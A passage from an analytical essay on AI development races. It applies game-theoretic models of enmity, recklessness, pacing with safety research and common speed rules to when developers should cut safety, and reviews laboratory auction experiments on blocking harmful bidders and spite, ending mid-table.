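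The LessWrong post has a similar example, in which a friendly but reckless rival is likely to win. A developer can raise its chance of winning to 50% by becoming just as reckless. With the algebra corrected by a reader, the developer should start cutting its safety only if its chance of winning is below 25%. This threshold doesn't depend on how reckless the rival is, because matching a more reckless rival means giving up more safety.

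The answer also depends heavily on k. If k were 2, as it might be in a very close race, any stake above 0.3 would keep the leader from easing off. If k were 0.5, the leader should ease off against all of these rivals. A participant in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, suggested that an AI might need to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world. Such precautions would slow a developer only a little, or even help it.

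### Reckless rivals and hostile rivals

The leader's stake can be split into two parts:

s_L − s_F(1 − e) = (s_L − s_F) + e·s_F.

The difference in safety, s_L − s_F, measures how much more reckless the rival is. The other part, e·s_F, is the rival's enmity multiplied by the probability that its AI works. When all teams choose the same safety level, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model if no team knows any team's capability, the difference is zero and only enmity makes them race.

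A rival's hostility adds little to the careful leader's stake when the rival is also reckless, because the rival's AI would usually fail, leaving little chance to use it against anyone. If the rival has a safety level of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.9, the leader's stake is 0.7 + 0.09 = 0.79, with only 0.09 due to enmity.

With p at 0.6, k at 1 and its own safety at 0.8, the leader must strongly fear the rival to justify not easing off. If the rival is friendly, its AI must be more than 80% likely to cause a disaster. If the rival is as careful as the leader, its success must be more than three-quarters as bad as a disaster. Success that bad is plausible only if winning brings great power over others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage as a key issue.

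A rival's hostility also matters less when a disaster would be worse. Suppose winning safely is worth 1 to the leader, a rival's success is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −9. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, where a disaster is 0 and winning is 1, the rival's success is worth 0.9, so the enmity is only 0.1. If the rival is as careful as the leader, the stake falls to 0.08. A leader that considers a disaster far worse than defeat therefore can't easily justify racing by pointing to its rival's hostility, and has to show that the rival is more reckless.

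*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about the dangers of superintelligence, cites Amodei's estimate that AI has a 10 to 25% chance of being catastrophic for civilization. That estimate covers AI as a whole, but suppose a leader applied it to its own AI. With the same p and k, a friendly rival's AI would have to be more than 70% likely to cause a disaster to justify not easing off if the leader's own risk were 10%, and more than 85% likely if it were 25%. The page argues that even if the danger is as low as Amodei believes, people should look for a third option besides never proceeding and charging ahead.

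#### Reducing each kind of fear

Sharing safety methods works well with a reckless but friendly rival. If the rival's safety rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the leader's stake in winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so the leader can slow down. If the rival is hostile, with an enmity of 0.9, raising its safety from 0.1 to 0.8 only reduces the stake from 0.79 to 0.72. The leader would also have to be sure that the methods didn't help the rival move faster.

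Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a promise by developers to give a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. This reduces the winner's gain and gives the losers less to envy.

Two teams with μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.8 that don't know anyone's capability could pledge half the profits to causes they value fairly highly. If they regard profits going there as 40% as bad as a disaster, Bova and colleagues' formulas imply that the pledge lowers their effective enmity to 0.5 and the risk of disaster from 37.5% to zero. Each team's average payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.6, even though the winner gives away half the profits.

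A pledge to share profits is less useful when a rival is feared for what it would do with its power. A share of the profits would do little to reassure a country that fears conquest. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a company with enormous profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge.

### When each side thinks it is the careful one

Two developers can race even without any enmity between them. Suppose each believes that its own safety level is 0.8 and the other's is 0.1, so each has a stake of 0.7. Each would be just as happy for the other to succeed, but thinks the other probably wouldn't. If the leader's chance of winning is 0.6 and the laggard's is 0.4, neither eases off.

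Each developer thinks it is the safer of the two, so at least one is wrong. If they are equally safe, at any level, the true stake is zero and both should ease off. With k at 1, the leader stops easing off only if it believes it is more than 60 percentage points safer than the laggard, while the laggard's threshold is 40 points. The laggard's threshold is lower because it is less likely to win, which makes extra safety worth less to it.

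Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this situation the "Saviour's Trap". In Tan's model, a developer decides whether to deploy its AI first or let its rival do so. If a disaster would cost it D, and it believes that its AI is safe with probability π_self and its rival's with probability π_rival, going first has an extra benefit of

D(π_self − π_rival).

A developer that puts the loss from a disaster at 1,000 and believes its AI is 10 percentage points safer than its rival's would value the added safety from winning at 100. If the disaster were ten times worse, that value would be 1,000. Tan concludes that the developers most worried about disaster, and about their rivals' weaker safeguards, have the strongest incentive to race. Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as people who justify moving fast on the grounds that they are more careful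 than their rivals.

This conclusion is too strong if the developer can also choose to be safer. A worse disaster gives it more reason to keep its rival from winning, but also more reason to make its own AI safe. When a disaster is so bad that nothing else matters, the easing-off rule becomes

p > k(s_L − s_F).

When p is 0.6 and k is 1, a leader that thinks it is 10 percentage points safer than its rival should still ease off, however bad the disaster would be.

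Developers' beliefs about their own care therefore matter a great deal, and there is some reason to doubt them. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. Coxon had worked at one of the two companies and did not regard it as the careful one, though his opinion is not a measurement of either company's safety. If he is right, the difference in safety between the companies may be small, and each has less to protect by winning than it thinks.

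Tan recommends mandatory safety audits by independent third parties, mainly so that developers can see how close their rivals are to deploying. An auditor who examined both companies could also tell them whether they are as careful as they believe.

### What the rule leaves out

#### How the rival responds

The easing-off rule treats the rival's safety as fixed, but a rival may respond to a slower leader by becoming more careful or by trying to overtake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines both possibilities in a model of two states. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. Even after a pause, one of the states eventually builds the AI.

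Suppose that each state values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0 and a disaster at −C, and that small advantages usually decide the race. If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state's odds of winning are about 4.5 times better than if both had raced or both had paused.

If a leader would win 90% of the time when both states make the same choice, then according to the paper's formulas it should pause even if the laggard races, as long as a disaster would be at least about as bad as a safe victory would be good. The laggard has much less to lose by racing, so it joins the pause only if a disaster would be at least about 3.7 times as bad as victory would be good. Between these two thresholds, the laggard exploits the leader's caution by racing, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

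The leader still does better by pausing. Its chance of winning falls from 90% to 67%, but the overall risk of disaster falls from 15% to 5%, because two times out of three the winner is now completely safe. So a leader can do better by pausing even if a laggard would exploit the pause.

The choice is harder for closely matched states. If each would win half the time, both race when C is below about 1.6. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects the other to race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues leave out the option of easing off (continuing with more safety), but they expect it to be the best choice in some narrow circumstances.

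The effect of fearing a rival depends on whether a pause means that nobody builds the AI. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, assumes that it does. On that assumption, a state that is confident its rival will pause chooses between leaving things as they are and building the AI alone. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, building is the worse choice once the risk of disaster is above 10%. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect this comparison, because the rival isn't building anything. Fear of the rival matters only if the state doubts that the rival will pause.

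In all of these, each developer decides only once, whereas a real leader can slow down now and speed up later if a trailing rival gets close. Models of races over time allow for this.

#### Other developers and the public

The rule assumes a single rival. Suppose the leader has a safety level of 0.8 and two friendly rivals, a careful one at 0.8 and a reckless one at 0.1. If the careful rival would gain 70% of any chance of winning the leader gives up, and the reckless one 30%, the leader's stake is only 0.21. With p at 0.6 and k at 1, the leader should ease off unless at least 86% of that chance would go to the reckless rival. The existence of a reckless competitor therefore doesn't by itself justify refusing to ease off, since a careful one may be more likely to take the leader's place.

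The rule also counts only the leader's own payoff. A disaster would hurt people who have no part in the race, and they may not share the leader's enmity. For someone who cares only about how careful the winner is, only a difference in safety between the companies could justify racing.

#### When a rival's success is worse than disaster

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. The easing-off rule still works for a leader with such an enmity, but that leader fears a careful rival more than a reckless one. At an enmity of 1.5, a leader with a safety level of 0.8 has a stake of 1.2 against a rival with a safety level of 0.8, but only 0.85 against one with a safety level of 0.1. Sharing safety methods would make this leader more afraid, because the rival's AI would be less likely to fail.

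Whether anyone could reasonably prefer a disaster to a rival's victory depends on the disaster. Bova and colleagues note that the model can also apply to disasters from which society would eventually recover, such as widespread damage to critical infrastructure. A government might prefer that to permanent domination by an enemy. If the disaster would kill everyone, the government would have to prefer the death of its own people to their defeat.

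## Races over time when a disaster would hit everyone

If a disaster would hit everyone, all developers that can wait and learn more about the dangers seem to have a good reason to do so. Some models of races over time support this idea and others contradict it, mostly because they assume different things about what the rival does while the leader waits.

### A laggard that gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study a race in which states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. They find that a laggard waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile to the leader. If it is very hostile and not far behind, it deploys early and accepts a greater risk of disaster for a chance to win.

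A simple example shows why both conditions matter. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, let winning be worth 1 to the laggard, the leader's success 1 − e, and a disaster 0. If the laggard waits, the leader finishes safely. If the laggard deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise its attempt fails harmlessly and the leader still finishes safely. On average the gamble gives the laggard w + (1 − w − d)(1 − e), so it is better than waiting when

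e > d / (w + d).

More enmity can only make the gamble more attractive to the laggard. If w is 30% and d is 10%, the laggard gambles when its enmity is above 0.25. If it is so far behind that w is only 2%, and d is still 10%, its enmity has to be above 0.83.

If the laggard catches up, it has an even chance of winning safely when both sides wait, so it gambles only if its enmity is above 0.5. This is why Stafford and colleagues find that the shared risk can fall when a hostile laggard catches up. Close races are dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because a team must cut safety to win them, whereas here a state can also win by waiting.

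A laggard's gamble can also make a careful leader hurry. Suppose the leader could deploy now with a 5% risk of disaster, or wait a year and make its AI completely safe. If the laggard will wait too, the leader should wait. But if the laggard will gamble during that year, waiting means a 10% risk of disaster, so the leader does better to deploy now, even if it would be just as happy for the laggard to succeed. Fear of a reckless rival justifies racing here, but only because the leader's own risk is lower and its success would end the race before the laggard could gamble.

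Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can backfire if competitors were holding back because of the danger. In the example, a laggard with an enmity of 0.3 won't gamble if d is 15%, but it will if d is 12%. Lowering d from 15% to 12% therefore raises the risk of disaster from zero to 12%. Sharing safety methods helps if a rival would go ahead anyway, but a partial improvement can be worse than none if only the danger is stopping it.

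### What each side knows about the other

Whether a laggard gambles depends on how far behind it thinks it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine what such knowledge does to the risk. Their two states choose a safety level once and cannot wait, and luck plays a part, as in their 2022 model. A state whose score (capability minus safety) is higher by Δ wins with probability

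1 / (1 + exp(−mΔ)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

If two states know that they are equally capable, this formula and their payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(m·e), or complete safety if that is more than 1. With an enmity of 0.9, they choose complete safety when m is 2. When m is 6, they choose a safety level of only 0.37, so the risk of disaster is 63%. If they instead know that one is ahead by 0.5, the leader raises its safety level to 0.63 and the laggard lowers its own to 0.29. The overall risk falls to 46% because the leader usually wins.

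Revealing capabilities therefore makes one-sided races safer but close ones more dangerous. In the paper's main illustration, where enmity is 0.9, revealing capabilities is safer than letting each state know only its own as long as m is below 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Thinking it was behind, the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that it was actually ahead, with 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The United States also sped up its satellite programme after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, but in that case everyone could see what the Soviet Union had achieved. The United States launched its own satellite four months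 later.

These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they don't test it. The paper picks one case for each combination of gap (large or small) and information (public or private), and doesn't measure how much risk each programme took.

The model assumes that both states have the same enmity. Suppose instead that two equally capable states race with m at 6 and only one fears the other, with an enmity of 0.9. By the same formulas, the frightened state chooses a safety level of 0.80 and the other takes every precaution. The risk of disaster is 15%, compared with 63% when both are afraid. As in a Tullock contest, most of the damage arises only when the fear is mutual.

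### When waiting cannot prevent the disaster

Tan reaches the bleakest conclusion, which is that a bigger disaster does nothing to deter developers from deploying. Two developers are close to finishing, and the first to deploy wins a prize worth V after paying a cost I. The AI is safe with probability π, which increases with the time spent on safety research. A disaster costs each developer D, whoever causes it. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

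- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the developer that deploys first
- −(1 − π)D for the other

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π.

Suppose π is 50%, I is 10, D is 1,000 and V is 100. A developer that goes first can expect −460, and one that lets its rival go first can expect −500. Both therefore want to go first, even though without a rival, deploying would be worthwhile only if V were above 1,020. Tan calls values of V between 20 and 1,020 the "suicide region". If the disaster were ten times worse, the top of this range would rise to 10,020 and the bottom would stay at 20.

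The probability of a disaster makes some difference. If the AI had only a 10% chance of being safe, V would have to be above 100 for going first to be worthwhile, because the winner would probably never enjoy the prize.

This result depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous AI if the developer doesn't deploy its own. Waiting then changes who takes the risk but not how large it is. Neither would lose anything if both waited, but the model doesn't include that option in the comparison. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that decides not to strike first normally survives, so the full loss from a nuclear war counts against striking. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth more than 1,020.

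Tan also discusses a model from the RAND Corporation by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if a developer would lose more from the disaster than it could gain by moving first. So Tan's result applies to a leader that is sure its rival is about to deploy. It doesn't show that a leader a year or two ahead would be wrong to wait.

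The developers in the basic model are identical, and each cares only about losing the prize. Tan writes that the loser would also lose its sovereignty, but the equations include no harm from a rival's success. Suppose we add a hostile rival whose success would harm the developer by 20. Going first is then worthwhile at any positive V, not only when V is above 20. The size of the disaster still makes no difference, because hostility affects only what happens if the AI works.

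In the Saviour's Trap, a developer thinks its rival is more reckless, so the risk of disaster again affects whether it prefers to go first. For example, a developer that thinks its own AI is 50% likely to be safe and its rival's only 40% would rather go first even if winning were worth nothing.

Because the problem lies in the payoffs, Tan expects a smaller accident would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. One such rule could require developers to post collateral, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the example, the collateral would have to be 2,000 to make a developer take full account of the harm to both. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe, so the rule would work better for smaller disasters. The alternative is to share the prize, but the loser would need about 49.5% of it.

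### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the leader many more chances to change course. Two firms can see each other's capabilities and can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. A disaster is possible only while at least one firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. It can then happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

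Nobody wins this race. The firms earn profits throughout, which rise at a rate α with a firm's own progress and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard (the rate at which a disaster is likely to strike) is the same however far the firms have gone beyond the safe level. The outcome then depends on two limits:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, and both racing forever is an equilibrium.
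- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both possible.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but both racing forever is not.

The lower limit is the extra growth in profits that each firm gets when both race instead of keeping pace with safety. If the hazard is smaller than this, both firms prefer that they both race. The upper limit is what a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the hazard is larger than this, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even if the rival doesn't.

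Suppose a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 20%, the same progress by its rival lowers them by about 15%, and safety research moves at 40% of full speed. The limits are then 3% and 12% a year. A hazard of 2% a year counts as low, even though it adds up to a risk of about 18% over ten years. The firms accept it because in the model they care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

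Between the limits, the outcome depends on what the leader expects the laggard to do. If the leader slows down and the laggard responds as hoped, the laggard catches up and both then keep pace with safety research. If the laggard races on, the leader has lost its advantage for nothing. In one of the paper's examples, though, this mistake reduces the leader's expected profits by only about 1.5%.

Starting late also makes restraint harder. In the example with limits of 3% and 12%, suppose the hazard is 6% a year and the firms discount future profits at 10%. By the paper's formulas, two firms that are level will pause to let safety research catch up only if they are less than about two years of full-speed development beyond the safe level. At that limit, the pause would last almost five years, and beyond it the firms keep racing.

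#### Fear of a rival can help

Pacing is easier in this model when firms fear each other's progress more. If a year of the rival's progress lowered profits by 18% instead of 15%, the lower limit would fall from 3% to 1.2%, so the firms could agree to pace at a smaller hazard. This is because they gain less from racing together when they hurt each other more. The upper limit stays the same, because a firm cannot stop its rival's progress by racing.

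If one firm fears its rival more than the other does, the less fearful firm is harder to persuade to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is below the upper limit, restraint lasts only if each firm prefers it to a race between the two. A firm that loses a lot from its rival's progress has more to gain from mutual restraint. Enmity has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where one developer must win and racing can prevent a rival's success.

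#### Hidden progress

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company can race for some time before its rivals notice. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before progress becomes visible and affects profits and risk. If the delay is L years, a company that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. The response may then come too late for the threat of it to deter the company from racing.

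With the same figures as before, firms facing a hazard of 4% a year can sustain pacing only if each sees the other's progress within about 1.4 years. At 6%, they can tolerate a delay of about 4.3 years. Above 12%, they can sustain pacing however long the delay, and below 3%, even a very short delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding an outside evaluator in the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

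Tan is less hopeful about monitoring. It would let a leader relax while its rival is years from finishing, but near the end a laggard that sees it is about to lose might deploy an unsafe AI in self-defence. The results differ because deploying first wins everything in Tan's model, whereas a lead only raises profits in Fudenberg and Koh's. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who measure how decisive a lead is, similarly find that knowing a rival's capability does the most harm when a tiny lead settles the race. Openness is therefore safer while no single release can decide who wins.

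### Three labs and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan works out an example of how much slower AI companies would go if they all had to slow down together. Three identical companies, or labs, go through a "takeoff" that starts with AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its models more capable, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers.

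Slowing down has two opposite effects on the risk. Safety research has more time to prepare for each new level of capability, but the labs also spend longer at each dangerous level. With Gan's numbers, the extra preparation matters more:

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
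| No advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule sets the research share at 0.06%, the level that would be best for the three labs together. This is close to a halt, but the takeoff still ends after 69 months because the labs' total computing power doubles every six months.

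A lab will accept another month's delay only if the month reduces the danger enough. Under a common rule, the required reduction is just the monthly discount rate, r. For each of N racing labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π here is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, the common rule requires a reduction in accumulated hazard of 0.25% for each month of delay, and racing labs require 8.3%. Of this 8.3%, 0.25 comes from discounting and 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other labs. The other 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

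The contest's share of the difference in risk depends on which of the two causes is removed first, because they reinforce each other. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction to the common rule's 6%. If labs first start to take into account the danger they pose to one another, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same calculation gives an average of 44%.

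#### What the numbers mean

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of what real companies will do. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and sets κ so that they choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, but it can't show that they are doing so.

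The calibration fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 12%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10%. If those estimates are right about a full-speed takeoff, the labs in the model would put more than half their computing power into research even with no contest. The contrast between racing and a common rule depends less on the inputs. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, a common rule lengthens it to 84.

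#### Slowing down alone

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, the other two slow down from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is a large effect for one lab, though only 27% of the reduction that all three could achieve together. The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and with a smaller one they might race harder instead.

By Gan's formulas, the careful lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. A lab that cared about its own profits would not be this careful, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold.

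Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race because it doesn't limit speed. It could still reduce the risk of disaster by leading companies to do more safety research. If every lab raised its share for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond by putting 75% of their computing power into capability research. With the same safety effort, a common rule would reduce the risk to 4%. The model does not cover how well the audits would work.

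The labs in this model would also slow down if they all immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable. No lab could get ahead, so all would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Gan points out that real publication is slower and less complete, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. A lab that fears a particular foreign rival would have the most reason to object to publishing.

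### Whether winning stops the rival

The labs in Gan's model care about winning the prize, but not about which rival gets it if they lose. If we add a hostile rival whose victory would harm one lab by half the value of the prize, that lab's required reduction in danger for each month of delay rises from 8.3% to about 13%. The lab has more to gain from speed, and less to lose in a catastrophe because the chance of the rival winning already makes its future worse.

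A reckless rival would not give a lab extra reason to race. In Gan's model, each lab's research adds to the danger no matter who wins the prize, so beating a reckless lab doesn't make that lab's AI any safer. The same is true in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader only adds to the danger by pulling further ahead of safety research.

Racing to pre-empt a reckless rival makes sense in Tan's model, and in the example of the gambling laggard, because the first success ends the race. A commercial lead does not end the race, since competitors can still release a more dangerous model a month later. A careful leader can therefore justify racing against a reckless rival only if winning would stop that rival from going ahead, for example by giving the leader a decisive advantage or by persuading governments to step in.

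## What people do in laboratory auctions and races

The auction models assume that people will pay up to their full stake to keep a prize from a rival they fear. In laboratory experiments, where researchers can set the harm as a cash amount, people often spend much less. Many wait for someone else to block the rival, or give up once blocking gets expensive. Some people also bid too much because they want the winner to earn less, whether or not the winner would harm them.

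### Who pays to block a harmful bidder

In *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Auctions with Negative Externalities* (2013), Hu, Kagel and colleagues set two "regular" bidders against one "entrant". If the entrant wins, both regular bidders suffer a loss. Each bidder knows only its own value for the object.

In an open auction with a rising price, the theory predicts that a regular bidder will drop out before the price reaches its own value if the other regular bidder and the entrant are both still bidding. Suppose the object is worth 50 to a regular bidder and the price has reached 48. Winning now would earn it at most 2. If it drops out, the other regular bidder has to face the entrant alone, and will pay up to its own value plus the harm it would suffer if the entrant won. In a sealed-bid auction, a regular bidder cannot see whether the other one is still competing, so relying on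 the other to stop the entrant is riskier.

The experiment broadly supported both predictions. In the open auction, regular bidders left much of the blocking to each other, though less than the theory predicts. In the sealed-bid auction, they bid more aggressively than the entrant, and everyone bid more than in auctions without the harm.

Goeree, Offerman and Sloof (2004), in *Demand Reduction and Preemptive Bidding in Multi-Unit License Auctions*, made blocking harder by requiring two people to do it together. Two incumbents and an entrant competed for six identical licences, and nobody could buy more than three. Each bidder had a private value per licence between 0 and 100. If the entrant won even one licence, each incumbent lost 50 points in some groups, 100 in others and nothing in the rest. The incumbents could keep the entrant out only by buying three licences each. The participants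 were 144 students at the University of Amsterdam.

The incumbents blocked the entrant much less often than they would have if they had fought as hard as the theory allows:

| Auction | Harm to each incumbent | Entrant blocked, predicted | Entrant blocked, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 50 | 40% | 16% |
| Open | 100 | 54% | 17% |
| Sealed-bid | 50 | 38% | 19% |
| Sealed-bid | 100 | 42% | 15% |

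Doubling the harm did not significantly change how often the entrant got in. In the open auction, incumbents who let the entrant in are not necessarily irrational, because there is a second equilibrium in which all three bidders ask for two licences each and pay nothing. An incumbent that expects the others to do this cannot keep the entrant out by itself. The sealed-bid auction has no such equilibrium, but the incumbents did no better there.

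In the sealed-bid auction, the seller's average revenue rose from 152 points with no harm to 182 with a harm of 50 and 196 with a harm of 100, although the second increase was not statistically significant. Almost all of the extra money came from bidders who wanted the licences anyway. Incumbents with values above 50 bid an average of 39 per licence when the harm was 100, up from 29 with no harm. Entrants with high values also raised their bids, to about 40, presumably because they expected stronger competition.

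Bidders with values below 50 hardly changed their bids. In theory, an incumbent with no use for a licence should still have bid about 17 when the harm was 100, but incumbents with low values were unwilling to bid more than a licence was worth to them. In the open auction, the incumbents kept the entrant out at a price above the lower of their two values in less than 2% of cases. So fear led these students to pay more for a licence they already wanted, but they rarely paid out of fear alone, as a company does when it buys a patent only to keep it from a competitor.

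Goeree and colleagues suggest that the incumbents were avoiding the worst outcome, in which one overpays, the other gives up, and the entrant gets in anyway. The bids support this. With a harm of 50, serious blocking became more common than sharing the licences only when both incumbents had values of at least about 60. With a harm of 100, values of about 40 were enough.

In around a fifth of the open auctions with harm, both incumbents first bid for three licences, but one gave up while the price was still well below its value. The other usually gave up too, since it could not block the entrant alone. Goeree and colleagues call these "cheap preemptive attempts". With a harm of 100, they were almost as common as serious attempts.

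#### Harm compared with benefit

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Auctions with Externalities*, compared three-bidder auctions in which the third bidder's victory harms the other two with auctions in which it benefits them. All three bidders knew one another's values. When the third bidder's victory is harmful, each of the other two would like the other to pay to block it. When it is beneficial, both may do best to hold back and let the third bidder win, but each has to trust the other to do the same. If the object is worth 10 to you and you would gain 6 from the third bidder's victory, you would pay only up to 4 to beat the third bidder but up to 10 to beat the other one.

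Participants failed more often to coordinate on holding back than to block. Park and colleagues conclude that people react more strongly to harms than to benefits. *Auctions with Externalities* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same kind of auction, found that participants often bid more than the theory predicts, and found no evidence that they learned to do better. Overbidding was especially common in second-price auctions, where it made the outcome less efficient, particularly when there was a harm.

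The bidders in Amsterdam seem too timid by comparison. One likely reason is that they needed a partner to block the entrant and didn't know how much the partner valued a licence.

### Spite

People sometimes overbid for reasons other than harm, such as spite. A spiteful bidder dislikes seeing a rival do well, so its loss depends on how much the winner earns, while a bidder harmed by the rival's victory loses the same amount whatever the winner pays. Suppose a rival values an object at 80. If its victory would harm you by 30, you lose 30 whether it pays 50 or 79. If you are only spiteful, you mind much less if it pays 79, because it then earns only 1.

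The two motives therefore lead to different bids. A bidder that fears a rival's victory tries to win, while a spiteful bidder in a second-price auction can be content to lose after pushing up the price the winner pays.

Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, found signs of spite in second-price auctions where one bidder's win didn't harm the others. Groups of four students bid three times with the same values, knowing first only their own value, then also one rival's, and finally everyone's. Learning rivals' values shouldn't change anyone's bid, because the best bid in such an auction is always one's own value.

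When students learned that the rival valued the object more than they did, the share of their bids that were above their own value rose from 14% to 32%. The share fell slightly, from 14% to 12%, among students who learned that they valued it more than the rival did. About 90% of the overbids by students with the lower value did not exceed the rival's value, and many were just below it. These students were raising the price, and few of them seem to have been trying to win. Afterwards, 24 of the 40 participants in these auctions said they had overbid, and 12 of them volunteered that they had done it to reduce the winner's earnings.

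#### An auction that protects the winner

Bartling and Netzer (2014), in *An Externality-Robust Auction*, designed an auction in which spite should not affect bids. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, but every bidder also receives a bonus that depends only on what it bid. Their experiment had two bidders, with values drawn at random from 1 to 100, and a bid of b earned a bonus of b(b − 1)/200. A bid of 50 earned 12.25 and a bid of 80 earned 31.6.

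The bonus makes it worthwhile to bid one's true value. If the rival does so, a bid of b wins with a probability of about b/100. A bidder with value v can then expect about

b(v − b)/100 + b²/200,

which is highest when b = v. A winner that bids its true value makes no profit on the object itself, and it would get its bonus even if it lost. A spiteful rival therefore can't reduce its earnings by bidding more.

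Bartling and Netzer compared this design with a second-price auction. To find out how much of the overbidding was aimed at a person, they also had some participants bid against a computer that replayed other people's earlier bids. There were 272 participants in total, mostly students in Zurich. On average, they bid this many points above their values:

| | Against a person | Against a computer |
|---|---|---|
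| Second-price auction | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Externality-robust auction | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Overbidding in the second-price auction fell by nearly two-thirds when participants bid against a computer, because there was nobody to hurt. The remaining 1.9 points can't be spite. Some of it may come from enjoying winning, which Bartling and Netzer measured by letting participants spend up to 20 points on a contest against the computer with no prize. Participants spent about 8 points on average, although some may have misunderstood the task. Those who spent more also tended to overbid more, but the link was statistically significant only in the auctions against the computer.

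The externality-robust auction prevents bidders from changing how much a rival earns, but it would not remove the kind of harm that BSN feared from the Agnellis. A bidder that would lose 30 if a rival won still has a reason to outbid that rival.

Spite also makes the blocking experiments harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues found the most overbidding in second-price auctions, the format in which a loser can make the winner pay more, so some of what looks like a strong reaction to harm may be spite. The two are even harder to tell apart outside the laboratory, and enmity in the AI race models covers both.

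### Safe and unsafe choices in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people recruited online played the part of companies in a technology race. The analysis covers 338 participants, of whom 44% were South African. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned a small payment each round:

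| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
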